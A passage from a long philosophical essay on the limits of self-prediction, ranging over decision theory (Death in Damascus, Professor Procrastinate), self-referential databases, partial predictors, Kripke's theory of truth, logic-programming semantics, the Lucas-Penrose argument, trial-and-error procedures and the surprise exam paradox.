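If he is inclined to flee, so that *p* is 0.9, Death is in Aleppo with probability 0.892, and staying in Damascus looks much safer. But if he changes his mind and *p* falls to 0.1, Death is in Damascus with probability 0.892, and Aleppo looks safer. Whichever city he expects to choose becomes the worse choice. The two are equally good only at *p* = 0.5, which is a fixed point of his deliberation.

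Rabinowicz uses this case against Spohn. The man's belief about his own act doesn't appear in Joyce's formula, but it affects one that does, his belief about where Death is. If the man assigned no probability to his own act, we couldn't explain why he keeps changing his mind.

It is less clear that this makes him a better chooser. At *p* = 0.5, he calculates a 50 percent chance of surviving in each city. Yet he also believes Death's forecast is 99 percent reliable, so his overall probability of surviving is only 1 percent. Evidential decision theory, which uses the probability of survival given each act, assigns 1 percent to each city without needing *p*.

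Levi argues that problems like this one aren't proper decision problems. His example is Newcomb's problem, in which someone has filled boxes with money according to a forecast of which ones the agent will take. He says that causal and ordinary decision theory give different recommendations only if we assign a probability to what the predictor has forecast, and this implies a probability for the agent's own act, just as with the lemons. Levi holds that deliberation rules out that probability. But the man in Damascus still has to choose where to sleep tomorrow night, and Levi's conclusion gives him little help.

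Some results in game theory also assume that players assign probabilities to their own moves. In 1987 Robert Aumann argued that rational players will reach a correlated equilibrium, in which their moves may depend on related signals. He assumed that all the players start with the same probabilities for every combination of moves, including their own. Rabinowicz doesn't know whether the result would hold without this assumption. Another common assumption, that everyone knows everyone is rational, is easier to replace. Each player can believe that all the others are rational without assuming that she is rational herself.

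### A chooser who rebels

Askell (2019), in *Does deliberation limit prediction?*, defends a separate claim, that it isn't always possible for the agent or anyone else to predict what a free agent will do, even with full information about the agent and the situation. Her example is Bob, who, like the bell machine, does whatever he hears he probably won't do and avoids whatever he hears he probably will.

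Askell compares Bob's case to the halting problem. The argument has three assumptions:

- One process correctly predicts every process.
- Another process does the opposite of any prediction it receives about itself.
- Someone runs the two together.

These claims can't all be true. In the halting problem we give up the first, and in the grandfather paradox we usually give up the second. Askell thinks we may have to give up the first for Bob, but isn't very worried, because the predictions that fail are ones that affect what he does.

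She also questions whether Joyce's fallacy is always a fallacy. If Bob enjoys surprising people, "they expect me to do this" is a good reason for him not to do it. He may even want to surprise himself, though this could be harder. If he can't help correctly predicting his act once he has formed the intention, he will never act against his own prediction.

Bob's case doesn't support Levi's thesis, however. Bob is unpredictable because of how he reacts to predictions, not because he is deliberating. A customer who hears that she will probably order tea can still order it.

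### Professor Procrastinate

Ledwig (2005) argues in *The no probabilities for acts-principle* that Spohn's principle is best understood as applying to acts that the agent can perform now. This reading allows predictions about later choices, and a well-known example by Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter (1986) depends on such a prediction.

Professor Procrastinate receives an invitation to review a book. He is the best person for the job, and it would be best if he accepted and wrote the review. But he knows that if he accepts, he will keep putting it off and never write it, which would be worse than letting someone else do it. Only his own future choices would stop him from writing it. Should he accept?

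Jackson and Pargetter, who defend actualism, say Professor Procrastinate should not accept the invitation to write a review, because he would not write it if he accepted. Oddly, they also hold that he ought to accept and write it. Possibilists say he should accept, because he could write the review.

He could decide by comparing expected values. Suppose his own review would be worth 10, somebody else's 6, and no review 0. He should then accept only if he is more than 60 percent likely to write it.

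Berislav Marušić objects to relying on such predictions because he thinks that someone who consults evidence about what they will do, when the matter is up to them, treats it as though it weren't. He calls this epistemic evasion. White disagrees. His example is someone who would like to call their mother on Mother's Day but will probably say something cruel once she is on the phone. This person can't settle now how they will speak later, because they may abandon any resolution they make. They can admit this and still accept full responsibility for what they say. White thinks the right thing may be to send an email instead.

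But White also thinks expected value reasoning permits too much. A friend has told Pierre an embarrassing secret, expecting him to keep it, but Pierre knows he will almost certainly reveal it sooner or later. He decides to tell it now, while it will get a laugh. The calculation seems to favor telling, since a betrayal that will happen anyway would at least do some good, but White thinks Pierre is merely excusing himself.

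White explains the difference by comparing the reasons for choosing second best. Sending the email avoids hurting the mother, which is also a reason to take the best course, calling and being kind. Getting a laugh isn't a reason for Pierre to keep the secret, because he would have to give up the laugh to keep it. White therefore proposes an anti-opportunism constraint, under which a person may plan around a predicted failing but may not use it to gain something they would otherwise have to give up. Under this constraint, the professor may decline the review so that somebody writes it, because writing it himself would serve that aim even better.

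White is less sure about Patty, who is trying to quit smoking but keeps her last pack because she will probably start again and cigarettes are expensive. Keeping the pack gives her nothing that a stronger person would have to give up, so the constraint allows it. Yet it also makes her more likely to fail. White suggests that when a step would help people succeed, they should perhaps give less weight to the consequences of failing, but he doesn't commit to this.

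### Certain, but still up to you

Many defenders of the view that deliberation excludes prediction rely on a distinction, inherited from Kant, between the standpoint of an observer, who treats an act as an event to predict, and that of the agent, who treats it as something to decide. Hieronymi (2026), in *Prediction and Decision*, a draft paper for the Aristotelian Society, would drop the metaphor of standpoints. She thinks there are just two questions, whether you *will* do something and whether *to* do it, and that one person can consider both, though different reasons bear on each.

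Philosophers usually discuss cases in which the two answers conflict, as they do for Professor Procrastinate. Hieronymi begins with happy cases, in which people predict that they will do what they have good reason to do. Suppose your closest friend is sure you will decide to adopt a child, and you trust your friend's judgment enough to be sure too. You still haven't decided, because you don't yet see the reasons the way your friend expects you to. As you work through them and start to agree, you don't need to forget the prediction, and if anything you become more confident in it.

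Hieronymi argues that whether an outcome is uncertain is a separate question from whether it depends on you. On this view, an opponent who says that you must regard the future as open in order to decide about it confuses the two. A person with a 30 percent chance of developing an incurable genetic disease faces an uncertain future that no decision can change. You are certain of the adoption, by contrast, but it will happen only because you decide that it should.

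If the adoption case is possible, Ginet was wrong that nobody can know a decision in advance, and the second step of Levi's argument is also doubtful, because an option can remain open to someone who is sure she won't take it. An opponent could insist that a friend's word never provides complete certainty. That would save the weak thesis but make it much less interesting, since people lack complete certainty about most things they claim to know.

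Cases in which you can predict your own choice don't refute Spohn, though. His point is that the probability of an act gives no support to that act, whether or not you assign it one. You may be sure that you will adopt the child, but your certainty isn't one of your reasons for doing it.

In his 2007 reply, Levi says that an agent could have such probabilities while deliberating, but that they would be a "useless epiphenomenon". They become incoherent only on further assumptions, including that they determine betting prices and that the rules of rational choice must sometimes exclude an available option. His thesis is therefore a norm about which probabilities a deliberating person *should* have. White's constraint is also a norm, and Pierre shows how easily people can break it.

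Two of the limits are impossibilities. Nobody can tell Bob a probability that matches what he then does, as long as he keeps to his rule. A prediction also can't take the place of a decision. Hieronymi imagines that neuroscientists have put a chip in your brain and tell you it will make you decide to go for a walk at lunchtime. You may believe them completely, but to walk intentionally, you still have to decide to go.

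This applies to the professor too. Suppose he has accepted the review and it is the last evening before the deadline. He may be sure that he won't write the review, but he still has to choose whether to write it. If he spends the evening watching television, he has decided to do that. Hieronymi regards this as ordinary weakness of will, which is no more puzzling when the professor has predicted it.

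## What a refusal to answer achieves

The professor can't avoid choosing by doing nothing, because doing nothing is one of his options. The database can avoid a false answer by leaving its screen blank at noon, but a false answer would lead to a contradiction only with further assumptions. People often describe such a refusal as a trade, in which a system that can describe itself gives up completeness to stay consistent. Ismael similarly writes that an embedded agent's worldview is incomplete "on pain of contradiction". That fits Gödel's theorem, but not the database's refusal on its own.

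### A wrong answer and a contradiction

Suppose the database shows "no". That answer means that the screen in Room 12 does not show "no" at noon. This is false, but it creates a contradiction only if the database's files also contain a conflicting statement, such as the entry "Room 12, noon: 'no'" in a log of everything the screens display. The database stays consistent if it has no log, or if the log lists screens by serial number and nothing in the files connects the number to Room 12.

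A wrong "yes" is harder to turn into a contradiction. The database contains the statement that the screen shows "no", and the log has an entry for "yes", but these conflict only if the database also has a rule that a screen shows one word at a time.

The distinction matters because in classical logic every statement follows from a contradiction. Suppose the screen both shows "no" and doesn't show "no". Since it shows "no", either it shows "no" or there are no monkeys in Costa Rica. Since it also doesn't show "no", there are no monkeys in Costa Rica. A database that contained a contradiction and drew every conclusion from it would be useless on all subjects, while a false statement about a screen affects only the conclusions that depend on it.

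Because the formal system *S* can check its own proofs, its theorems necessarily include a log of what it has proved. A proof of *G* therefore leads directly to a contradiction, while a wrong word on the screen doesn't.

Ismael agrees that no contradiction arises at the level of physics, where pixels light up or stay dark. She places the problem entirely at the level of representation. Even at that level, one wrong word isn't enough to produce a contradiction.

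### What the silent database leaves out

When the screen is blank, the true answer is "no" and the screen doesn't show it, much as *S* has no proof of *G*. But a programmer can tell the database to show nothing whenever both words would be false. No such instruction can keep *S* from proving *G*, because *S* proves whatever follows from its axioms. It leaves *G* unproved only if it is consistent. If a mistake in the axioms made *S* inconsistent, it would prove every sentence, including *G*.

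The policy limits the database very little. In her reply to commentators, Ismael notes that a weaker kind of completeness, "in positive respects", causes no trouble. For example, if someone asks the database to display whatever its screen shows at noon, any word it shows is correct. The difficulty comes from demanding truthful answers to all yes-or-no questions.

People can even learn the answer from a refusal. Suppose the screen shows "Either word would be false here". This is true, and anyone who reads it can see that the screen isn't showing "no". Similarly, *S* can prove "If *S* is consistent, then *G*". A reader who trusts that *S* is consistent can then conclude that *G* is true.

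The message "I don't know" is riskier because it can be false. If the database has worked out that its screen won't show "no", it already has the answer. A refusal is safe only if it makes no false claim.

### Programs that never answer

In the 1930s Alonzo Church proposed a precise definition of the functions that a mechanical procedure can compute. Stephen Kleene later recalled that he tried to refute the proposal with a diagonal argument but became a supporter overnight. The argument fails against partial functions, which give results for some inputs but not others. A program that runs forever on some inputs computes a partial function.

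Number all programs, and let φₙ(*m*) be the result of program *n* on input *m*. Now define

*d*(*n*) = φₙ(*n*) + 1

If every program on the list always finished, *d* would differ from all of them, so the list would be missing a function that a computer can calculate. But some programs run forever, and *d* is simply the function that one of the listed programs computes, say program *k*. Therefore

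φₖ(*k*) = φₖ(*k*) + 1

No number equals itself plus one, so neither side of the equation has a value, and there is no contradiction. Program *k* never finishes, because it would first have to get its own result and then add one to it.

The same thing happens with predictions. Let program *C* run a predictor *P* on *C*'s own description and print the opposite of what *P* predicts. If *P* always answers, it is wrong about *C*. But a *partial predictor*, which may give no answer to some questions, can avoid ever being wrong. If *P* runs forever on *C*, then *C* never gets a prediction to reverse and prints nothing either. Giving no answer is therefore a fixed point of the reversal rule.

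Whether *P* has missed a truth depends on the question. No word correctly answers "Which word will *C* print?", so *P* leaves nothing out. The correct answer to "Will *C* print 'yes'?" is "no", and *P* fails to give it, like the database at noon.

*C* can't react to *P*'s silence because it can never detect that the silence is permanent. If *P* instead prints "pass" when it refuses to answer, a programmer can build a device that prints "yes" whenever it receives "pass". *P* still makes no false prediction, but the device now produces a definite output that *P* failed to predict.

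*P* also can't always announce a refusal instead of running forever. Suppose a program could compute *d* wherever *d* has a value and give 0 everywhere else. It would finish on every input, including its own number, where its result would have to equal itself plus one. So no such program exists. *P* can avoid running forever by passing on any question it hasn't settled within a million steps, but it will then pass on some questions it would have answered with more time.

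A predictor can avoid error by never answering. The diagonal argument shows that *P* must leave some questions unanswered to avoid error. Adding useless instructions to *C* produces infinitely many variants, and *P* must give no answer for any of them.

### A sentence with no truth value

In 1975 Saul Kripke used gaps of this kind in a theory of truth. He wanted a language whose word "true" could apply to the language's own sentences, including the liar sentence, "This sentence is not true".

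Kripke's construction works in rounds. At the start, "true" is undefined for every sentence. The first round gives values to sentences that don't depend on that word, so "Snow is white" comes out true. The next gives a value to "'Snow is white' is true", and so on. Kripke mainly used rules that Kleene had devised for partial functions. "Not *A*" has no value if *A* has none, but "*A* or *B*" is true if either part is true, even if the other has no value. Later rounds add values and never change earlier ones, so eventually another round adds nothing.

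The liar never gets a value, because we would first need to know whether it is true, and no round settles that. "This sentence is true" doesn't get a value either, but we could declare it true or false at the start and the construction would still work. Neither declaration works for the liar. The self-confirming question differs from the noon question in the same way.

On Kripke's theory, someone who refuses to assert either the liar sentence or its denial therefore leaves out no truth, whereas the silent database does. But anyone who explains the theory will want to add that the liar sentence isn't true. That seems correct, yet it is exactly what the liar sentence states, and in Kripke's language that statement has no truth value. Kripke accepted that such remarks belong to a richer language. So an outsider can still truthfully say something that can't be truthfully said in the original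 language, whereas the truth the database omits is only missing from its screen.

### One rule in a database

A deductive database stores facts and rules and works out its answers from both. The rules can contain the word "not", which here means that the database has no grounds for believing something. Lifschitz's *Thirteen Definitions of a Stable Model* describes this kind of negation as expressing the absence of belief.

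We can write the noon question as a rule of this kind. Let *p* be "The screen shows 'no' at noon". A database that must answer either "yes" or "no" will show "no" if it has no grounds for *p*. So

*p* if not *p*

In ordinary logic, "if not *p*, then *p*" is harmless because it is equivalent to *p*. But in a deductive database, the only ground for *p* is that there are no grounds for *p*.

*The Stable Model Semantics for Logic Programming* (Gelfond and Lifschitz, 1988) proposed a way to check whether a set of beliefs fits a set of rules.

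1. Guess the set *M* of statements that the database should accept.
2. Delete every rule with a condition "not *B*" where *B* is in *M*.
3. Delete the "not" conditions from the remaining rules, because the guess satisfies them.
4. Work out what follows from the rules that are left. If the result is exactly *M*, then *M* is a stable model.

An ordinary example, adapted from one of Lifschitz's, is a club with two members, Rosa and Tom. Rosa is banned, and members may enter if they are not banned. Suppose we guess that the database should accept both memberships, Rosa's ban and "Tom may enter". Step 2 deletes the entry rule for Rosa, and Step 3 turns Tom's into "Tom may enter if he is a member". The result matches the guess. If we instead guess that Tom is also banned, Step 2 deletes both entry rules and nothing left supports a ban on Tom, so that guess fails.

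For "*p* if not *p*", there are only two guesses.

| Guess | What is left of the rule | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | *p*, with no condition | *p* |
| *p* | nothing | nothing |

Each guess produces the other, so the rule has no stable model. The two words on the screen give the same result.

This rule also disables the rest of the database. Suppose someone adds it to a million facts about monkeys. A guess has to match as a whole, so every guess now fails, even one that is right about all the monkeys. The database has no stable model and therefore no official answer to any question. This is almost as bad as a contradiction, although the rule doesn't contradict any of the facts.

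Allen Van Gelder, Kenneth Ross and John Schlipf developed an alternative called the well-founded semantics, set out in full in 1991, which allows a statement to be true, false or undefined. To find the values, we can start with everything undefined and repeatedly simplify the rules using the values we have so far, until nothing changes. If *p* is undefined, "*p* if not *p*" becomes "*p* if undefined". We can't conclude that *p* is true, because the condition isn't true, or that it's false, because the rule might still apply. So *p* stays undefined and the calculation stops. The facts about monkeys become true in the first round and stay true.

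Baumgartner's *The Well-Founded Model* gives the example of a game in which a position is winning if some move from it leads to a position that isn't. Position *c* has a move to *d*, and *d* has no moves, so *c* is winning and *d* is not. Positions *a* and *b* lead only to each other. The rules have two stable models, one where *a* is winning and one where *b* is, while the well-founded semantics leaves both undefined. A position whose only move leads back to itself would be winning if it isn't winning, which is "*p* if not *p*" again. Two players could repeat that move forever, so it makes sense to leave the position undefined.

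The self-confirming question becomes the rule "*q* if *q*", where *q* is "The screen shows 'yes' at noon". Both methods make *q* false because nothing supports it except itself. A database that used either method would correctly show "no".

"Undefined" suits the noon screen less well than the game. If the database shows the word "undefined", or nothing, then the screen doesn't show "no", and *p* is false. The rule no longer describes the database, because under the rule, failing to find grounds for *p* puts "no" on the screen. "Undefined" is still correct about what the rule supports, but we can't learn from it what is on the screen.

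### Cameras and readers

Under the well-founded method, the undefined value of *p* doesn't affect the monkeys, but it does affect anything that depends on *p*. If a camera records "no" whenever the screen shows it, the recording is undefined too, and so is what someone says after watching it. Ismael raises this difficulty for any attempt to isolate the noon question. In her later reply, she adds that whether the effects can be contained depends on the setting.

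Undefinedness sometimes spreads unnecessarily. Suppose a lamp comes on if *p* and also if not *p*. The lamp will be on either way, but the well-founded method leaves it undefined because neither condition has a value.

Ismael's objection is strong against the claim that the noon question has no true answer, but much weaker against a database that stores the answer without displaying it. Such a database can store the fact that the screen in Room 12 will be blank, infer that the camera will record a blank screen and that a visitor will report seeing nothing, and display all of this in Room 13. To do this, it needs information about its own policy of not answering. If it treated its noon output as unknown, it would also have to leave the questions about the camera and the visitor open.

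On the screen in Room 12, the unanswerable questions multiply. "Will the camera record 'no' at noon?" is as self-defeating as the original, provided the camera works. Every reliable instrument that engineers connect to the screen adds another such question, but a less reliable connection may not. If the visitor is probably looking out of the window, the database can answer "no" to "Will the visitor see 'no' on the screen?" and will probably be right.

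### Questions about silence

Someone might try to trap the silent database by asking about silence. The question "Will the screen be blank at noon?" doesn't work, because the database can show "no" and be right. A better attempt is "Will the screen be blank or show 'no' at noon?"

- If the screen shows "yes", it is neither blank nor showing "no", so "yes" is false.
- If it shows "no", the correct answer is "yes", so "no" is false.
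- If it is blank, the correct answer is "yes", and the screen doesn't show it.

A predictor that stays silent still avoids falsehood, because it asserts nothing. Its silence makes "yes" the correct answer, which it doesn't give. The only difference from the noon question is that the correct answer there was "no".

We could cover other kinds of refusal by asking whether the screen will show anything other than "yes", where a blank counts as something else. If the screen then showed a blank, a question mark or a picture of a monkey, "yes" would be the correct answer, but the predictor wouldn't have given it. None of these outputs would be false, because they assert nothing, and the same is true of any other output that asserts nothing, however the questioner extends the list.

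The database loses this protection if somebody counts a blank screen as an answer. Suppose a clerk writes down the database's answer at noon and treats a blank as "no". This helps with the original noon question, because a blank screen isn't showing "no" and so the clerk's "no" is correct. But the database is now certain to fail on "Will the screen be blank or show 'no'?" If the screen is blank, the correct answer is "yes", but the clerk writes "no".

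If the clerk instead treats a blank as "yes", the blank becomes a correct answer to the question about silence and a wrong answer to the noon question. Under either rule the clerk can only write "yes" or "no", and some question about the screen makes that entry wrong. The simplest question, "Will the clerk write 'no'?", is about the entry itself and makes it wrong under both rules.

Deductive databases often work like the first clerk. When Gelfond and Lifschitz's method picks out one stable model, the database answers "yes" if the statement is in the model and "no" otherwise, so it treats a statement it has no grounds for as false. This is useful for most questions, since an airline's database, for example, doesn't need to list every flight that doesn't exist. But a database that can only say "yes" or "no" can't decline to answer.

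### Knowing without saying

*Minds, Machines and Goedel* (1961), by the philosopher J. R. Lucas, uses a gap in what a machine can output to argue that human minds are not machines. Lucas considered a machine that produces theorems of arithmetic. Its operations correspond to a formal system, so if it is consistent, there is a Gödel sentence that it can't produce but that "we can see to be true". He concluded that no such machine is a complete model of a mind. In a 2003 retrospect, *Minds, Machines and Gödel*, Lucas explains that he preferred Gödel's theorem to Turing's, although Turing's is easier to prove, because Gödel's shows that the sentence is true as well as unprovable.

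C. H. Whiteley replied in *Minds, Machines and Godel* (1962) that he did not believe "a kind of logical conjuring-trick" could settle the matter. People remember his reply for the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula," as given in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem*. If Lucas asserts it and is consistent, it is false. If he can't assert it consistently, it is true, and anyone else can say so. Lucas therefore has a limitation much like the machine's.

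As with the database, asserting Whiteley's sentence is at first only a mistake. It becomes a contradiction when Lucas also admits that he has asserted it and that he is consistent. His obvious escape is to keep quiet, even though he can see that the sentence is true.

A machine can escape in the same way. In an online discussion in 2013, Jesse Mazer imagined a community of mathematicians, perhaps copies of human minds, living inside a computer simulation. When they agree that they have proved a statement, they enter it at a special terminal, and the outside world receives only the list of these statements. Their world keeps growing, so a computer inside it eventually has enough memory to hold the simulation's initial state and rules. The mathematicians use these to construct the Gödel sentence for the whole simulation, which amounts to "You will never enter this sentence at the terminal".

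The simulation's inhabitants understand the sentence as well as any outsider does. They don't enter it, because that would make it false, but they can agree among themselves that it is true. Everyone in the simulation may therefore know the sentence is true, even though the simulation as a whole never outputs it.

Paul Benacerraf objected to Lucas in 1967 that a mind's program might be too complicated for the mind to find its own Gödel sentence. Mazer's mathematicians avoid this problem because their computer receives the program. They can't be certain it is the right one, but they can run it and compare the results with their own history, though the comparison always lags some way behind the present.

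Lucas would also find it hard to be sure that his own Gödel sentence is true, because he would have to know that he is consistent. By Gödel's second theorem, a sufficiently strong consistent system can't prove its own consistency. Lucas replied that human inconsistencies are "mistakes rather than set policies", and that people usually drop them when they notice. The mathematicians have a simpler requirement, which is to trust that nobody will ever type the Gödel sentence, even without meaning it. The terminal shows only what they type, so a false theorem elsewhere on the list doesn't put the Gödel sentence there, whereas it could if the list automatically included everything that followed from the theorems on it.

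The physicist Roger Penrose later revived Lucas's argument. Reducing Suffering's *Replies to the Lucas-Penrose Argument* objects that a computer could carry out whatever process lets people grasp a Gödel sentence, and that those operations need not look anything like a proof of it. Mazer's simulation illustrates this, because one program runs both the discussion and the terminal. Lucas's comparison is unfair because it sets everything a person can see against only the statements a machine officially produces.

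But private knowledge is an escape only because the sentence is about what people enter at a terminal. Douglas Hofstadter argued in 1981 that we wouldn't even believe Whiteley's sentence. The sentence "Nina will never believe this sentence" doesn't involve a terminal at all. If Nina ever believes it, she has a false belief, and if she never does, she fails to believe a true sentence. Keeping quiet doesn't help her, because the sentence is about what she believes.

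Nina is also in a harder position than the database, which can store an answer and leave the screen blank. She can follow the argument, so she may notice that she doesn't believe the sentence and see that it will be true if she never does. If she is confident that she never will, the natural next step is to conclude that the sentence is true. But then she would believe it, which would make it false. To avoid this false belief, she has to give up her confidence or refuse to draw a conclusion from premises she accepts.

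Nina would have the same problem even if her thoughts affected nothing else. Huw Price, in his commentary on Ismael, imagines angels who observe the world without intervening in it. Such an angel could know what every screen will show at noon. But if the sentence were about the angel's own beliefs, the angel couldn't believe it and be right either, because the sentence says that the angel doesn't believe it. Nina's brother can believe the sentence about Nina, and he is right if she never believes it.

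## What difference time makes

The database can leave the noon question to another screen, or it can wait until after noon to answer. If the screen was blank at noon, the database can correctly answer "no" at 12:01 to "Did the screen show 'no' at noon?" Waiting doesn't help *S* with Gödel's sentence *G*, because if *S* is consistent, it will never prove *G*, however long it runs.

This is the most obvious difference between the two limits. But the noon question has a date in it and *G* doesn't, so a fair test should compare two dated statements or two undated ones.

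### Rules with dates

The rule "*p* if not *p*", where *p* is "The screen shows 'no' at noon", has no stable model. With dates added, it becomes

*p* tomorrow if not *p* today

Suppose the calendar starts on a Monday, with nothing yet to support *p*. Then *p* is false on Monday, true on Tuesday, false on Wednesday, and so on, without contradiction. An electric doorbell works the same way. The current pulls the hammer across, which breaks the circuit, so the hammer falls back and closes it again.

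If the database follows this rule and shows "yes" on the other days, from Tuesday onwards it correctly answers "Did the screen show 'no' yesterday?" Adding dates removes the contradiction by changing the question to one about the previous day's answer.

*Dedalus* (Alvaro, Marczak and colleagues, 2009) describes a programming language for networks of computers that is built on this idea. Every fact has a timestamp, and a basic rule can draw a conclusion only for the same moment or the next one. This helps even with deleting a record. A record stays in the table unless someone deletes it, but someone can delete it only if it is there. Without timestamps, the record's presence would therefore depend on its own absence. Timestamps avoid this because the record can be there at one moment, when someone deletes it, and gone at the next.

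Alvaro and colleagues prove that such a program has a single well-defined outcome if its same-moment rules, taken alone, contain no loop through "not". That outcome may never settle. One of their examples swaps two values forever, and a similar program in Hellerstein (2010), *The Declarative Imperative*, switches between 0 and 1.

The full language also covers messages with unpredictable delays, and it doesn't require a message to arrive after it was sent. Alvaro and colleagues accept that this allows "temporal paradoxes". If the absence of a fact today could trigger a message that creates the fact today, "*p* if not *p*" would return.

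### A sentence about short proofs

Logic also has limits with a deadline, if we measure proof length instead of time. Let *B* be the sentence "*B* has no proof in *S* shorter than a million symbols", which can be constructed by the method Gödel used for *G*. As with *G*, a proof of *B* that short would let *S* prove the denial of *B* as well. So if *S* is consistent, it has no proof of *B* that short, and *B* is true.

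Unlike *G*, *B* also has a proof in *S*. Only finitely many strings are shorter than a million symbols, so *B* can be proved in *S* by checking that none of them is a proof of *B*. This proof is longer than a million symbols. With an alphabet of 50 symbols, the number of strings to check has about 1.7 million digits, so nobody will ever write the proof out.

Gödel pointed out in 1936 that a stronger system can enormously shorten the proofs of some theorems that a weaker system can already prove. For instance, if we add the axiom "*S* is consistent" to *S*, *B* has a fairly short proof, which is the argument two paragraphs back.

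Rohit Parikh showed in 1971 that a system can also have a short proof that a statement is provable, even when every proof of the statement itself is enormously long. *B* is an example. If *B* has no short proof, checking all the short strings will prove it, so *B* has a proof either way. This argument takes only a few pages in *S*. At noon, the database can similarly show "The answer will be on this screen at 12:01".

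| | Noon question | Sentence *B* |
|---|---|---|
| What can't be correct | showing "no" at noon | a proof shorter than a million symbols |
| Why not | it would make "no" the wrong answer | it would make *B* false |
| What settles the matter | a record that the screen was blank | a check that no short string proves *B* |
| Where the truth can appear | on the same screen at 12:01 | in a longer proof in *S* |
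| Result of breaking the limit | one false answer | *S* is inconsistent |

The match is imperfect because the database can also answer correctly at eleven o'clock, whereas *B* can't have a proof shorter than the limit. A closer equivalent is "Will the screen show 'no' at any time up to noon?", which the database can't truthfully answer "no" until noon has passed. Proof length also isn't really time, since the long proof of *B* is valid from the start. However, a machine that displays theorems in order of proof length would show *B* late.

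We can also remove the date from the question about the screen. Let sentence 9 be "This screen never shows sentence 9". If the screen ever shows it, the sentence is false. Otherwise it is true but never appears, however long we wait. At the end of each day the database can correctly record that sentence 9 hasn't appeared so far. In the same way, a consistent *S* proves "*G* has no proof shorter than *n* symbols" for every number *n*, but never proves that *G* has no proof at all.

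The difference at 12:01 is therefore mostly a difference between dated and undated statements. The remaining difference is that a screen eventually wears out, while a formal system never comes to an end. Once someone has scrapped this screen, the database can show sentence 9 on its replacement.

### Answers that can change

A predictor can also use time to correct itself. In 1965 Hilary Putnam studied procedures that may change their answer any finite number of times, with only the answer they settle on counting. He called the predicates that these procedures decide "trial and error predicates".

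Such a procedure can solve the halting problem, in a sense. Asked whether a program will ever stop, it answers "no" and starts running the program. If the program stops, the procedure changes its answer to "yes". It changes its answer at most once and always ends up with the right one, which no program can guarantee if it isn't allowed to revise its answer. But as long as the answer is still "no", nobody can be sure that it is final.

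Self-reference causes the same trouble as before, only later. Suppose someone asks the procedure "Will you settle on 'no' as your answer to this question?"

- If it settles on "yes", it hasn't settled on "no", so "yes" is wrong.
- If it settles on "no", the correct answer is "yes", so "no" is wrong.
- If it keeps changing its answer forever, it never settles on "no". The correct answer is then "no", which it gives again and again but never keeps.

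The endless changes take the place of the blank screen.

In 1975 Robert Jeroslow applied the idea to whole systems of axioms. These systems, which he called experimental logics, can drop statements as well as add them. The logical induction market can similarly keep revising its prices.

A system that can retract statements can eventually settle every sentence of arithmetic without contradiction, which Gödel's theorem rules out for *S*. Suppose *S* is sound, and a computer goes through the sentences of arithmetic in a fixed order. It accepts each sentence unless it has found a contradiction between that sentence, the axioms of *S* and its choices on earlier sentences, in which case it accepts the denial. It keeps looking for contradictions and revises its choices when it finds one. Its choice on the first sentence can change at most once. After that, its choice on the second can change at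 most once more, and so on, so every choice eventually becomes final.

The sentences the computer settles on are consistent and complete. Gödel's theorem allows this because no mechanical check can determine which sentences the computer will keep. If *G* comes first in the order, the computer accepts it and never has to take it back.

But the computer is still wrong about some things. Arithmetic can express a sentence equivalent to "The computer doesn't settle on accepting this sentence". If the computer settles on accepting the sentence, the sentence is false. If it settles on the denial, the denial is false, because the sentence is true. So the computer is unsound, just as a database is if it has to show "yes" or "no" at noon.

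### Simulating yourself takes too long

Predicting one's own behavior before it happens adds a deadline. Suppose a computer starts simulating itself in full detail at nine o'clock to find out what it will display at noon. Every simulated step takes at least one real step, so the simulation can't reach noon before the computer does. If each simulated step takes ten real ones, the simulation will have reached only 9:18 by noon.

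*A Turing test for free will* (Lloyd, 2013) gives a more general argument, based on a 1965 theorem by Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns.

1. Number all the programs that answer yes-or-no questions, and give each one a time limit that depends on the length of the program and the question. Count silence at the deadline as "no".
2. Suppose that a general predictor can work out any program's answer to any question within the same limit.
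3. A programmer can then write a contrary program. Given a number *k*, it finds program *k*'s answer to question *k* and gives the opposite answer, also within the limit.
4. The contrary program has a number of its own. Given that number, it has to answer the opposite of what it answers, which is impossible.

So any general method of prediction must sometimes take longer than the program it predicts, though it needn't take forever. According to Lloyd, if the limit is *T* steps, the contrary program can finish in a number of steps proportional to *T*². Lloyd concludes that people feel free because they can't know what they will decide without a process that takes at least as long as deciding.

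The argument is essentially Scriven's simulating device with a time limit. Counting silence as "no" prevents the predictor and the programs from avoiding mistakes by not answering. Lloyd also assumes that a computer can simulate any decision-maker, which he bases on the known laws of physics, and that reversing an answer takes no extra time. If it does take time, the argument rules out only predictors that are faster than the limit by some margin.

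The most important assumption is that the predictor works for every program. The theorem doesn't show that anyone who wants to know a particular decision must put in at least as much effort as the person making it, although Lloyd sometimes claims this. If a program counts to a billion and then always answers "yes", anyone who reads it can predict its answer in seconds. Lloyd used to study the menu at a restaurant in Santa Fe for a long time, feeling that anything was possible, but his wife always knew he would order the same half plate of chile rellenos.

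Whether a shortcut exists depends on the process. Krumm and Müller (2021), in *Computational irreducibility and compatibilism*, give the example of a gas planet, whose orbit Kepler's laws describe well without information about its gas molecules. Stephen Wolfram suggested that human behavior may be computationally irreducible, meaning that nobody can predict it without simulating every detail. Wolfram didn't define the term exactly, but Hervé Zwirn and Jean-Paul Delahaye later proposed a definition, under which an efficient program can't find the *n*th result of a process without also finding essentially all the earlier ones. It isn't clear how many processes meet this condition.

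Krumm and Müller conjecture that a computer usually has to imitate a program step by step to reproduce its results, however long the computer takes, but they could not settle whether this is true. They imagine a cook whose choice of breakfast depends on memories of his late wife. If the conjecture is right and the cook is a typical case, a computer that correctly predicts his breakfast has to contain something corresponding to those memories.

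A slow self-simulator gets the right answer too late, and a faster computer would get it sooner. The database in the noon example, however, may have the right answer hours in advance and still be unable to show it.

### The surprise exam

The best-known puzzle about predicting one's own knowledge over time is the surprise examination. A teacher announces that there will be an exam one day next week, and that the students won't know which day until it comes. The students reason that the exam can't be on Friday, because by Thursday evening they would know that only Friday was left. With Friday excluded, they would know by Wednesday evening if the exam was on Thursday, so it can't be on Thursday either. The same reasoning excludes every other day, and they conclude that there will be no surprise exam. The teacher gives the exam on Wednesday, and the students are surprised.

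The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Paradoxes* reports that this way of eliminating possibilities appears in German folktales from 1756. By 1998, when Chow's *The Surprise Examination or Unexpected Hanging Paradox* appeared, philosophers and mathematicians had published nearly a hundred papers on the puzzle without agreeing on a solution.

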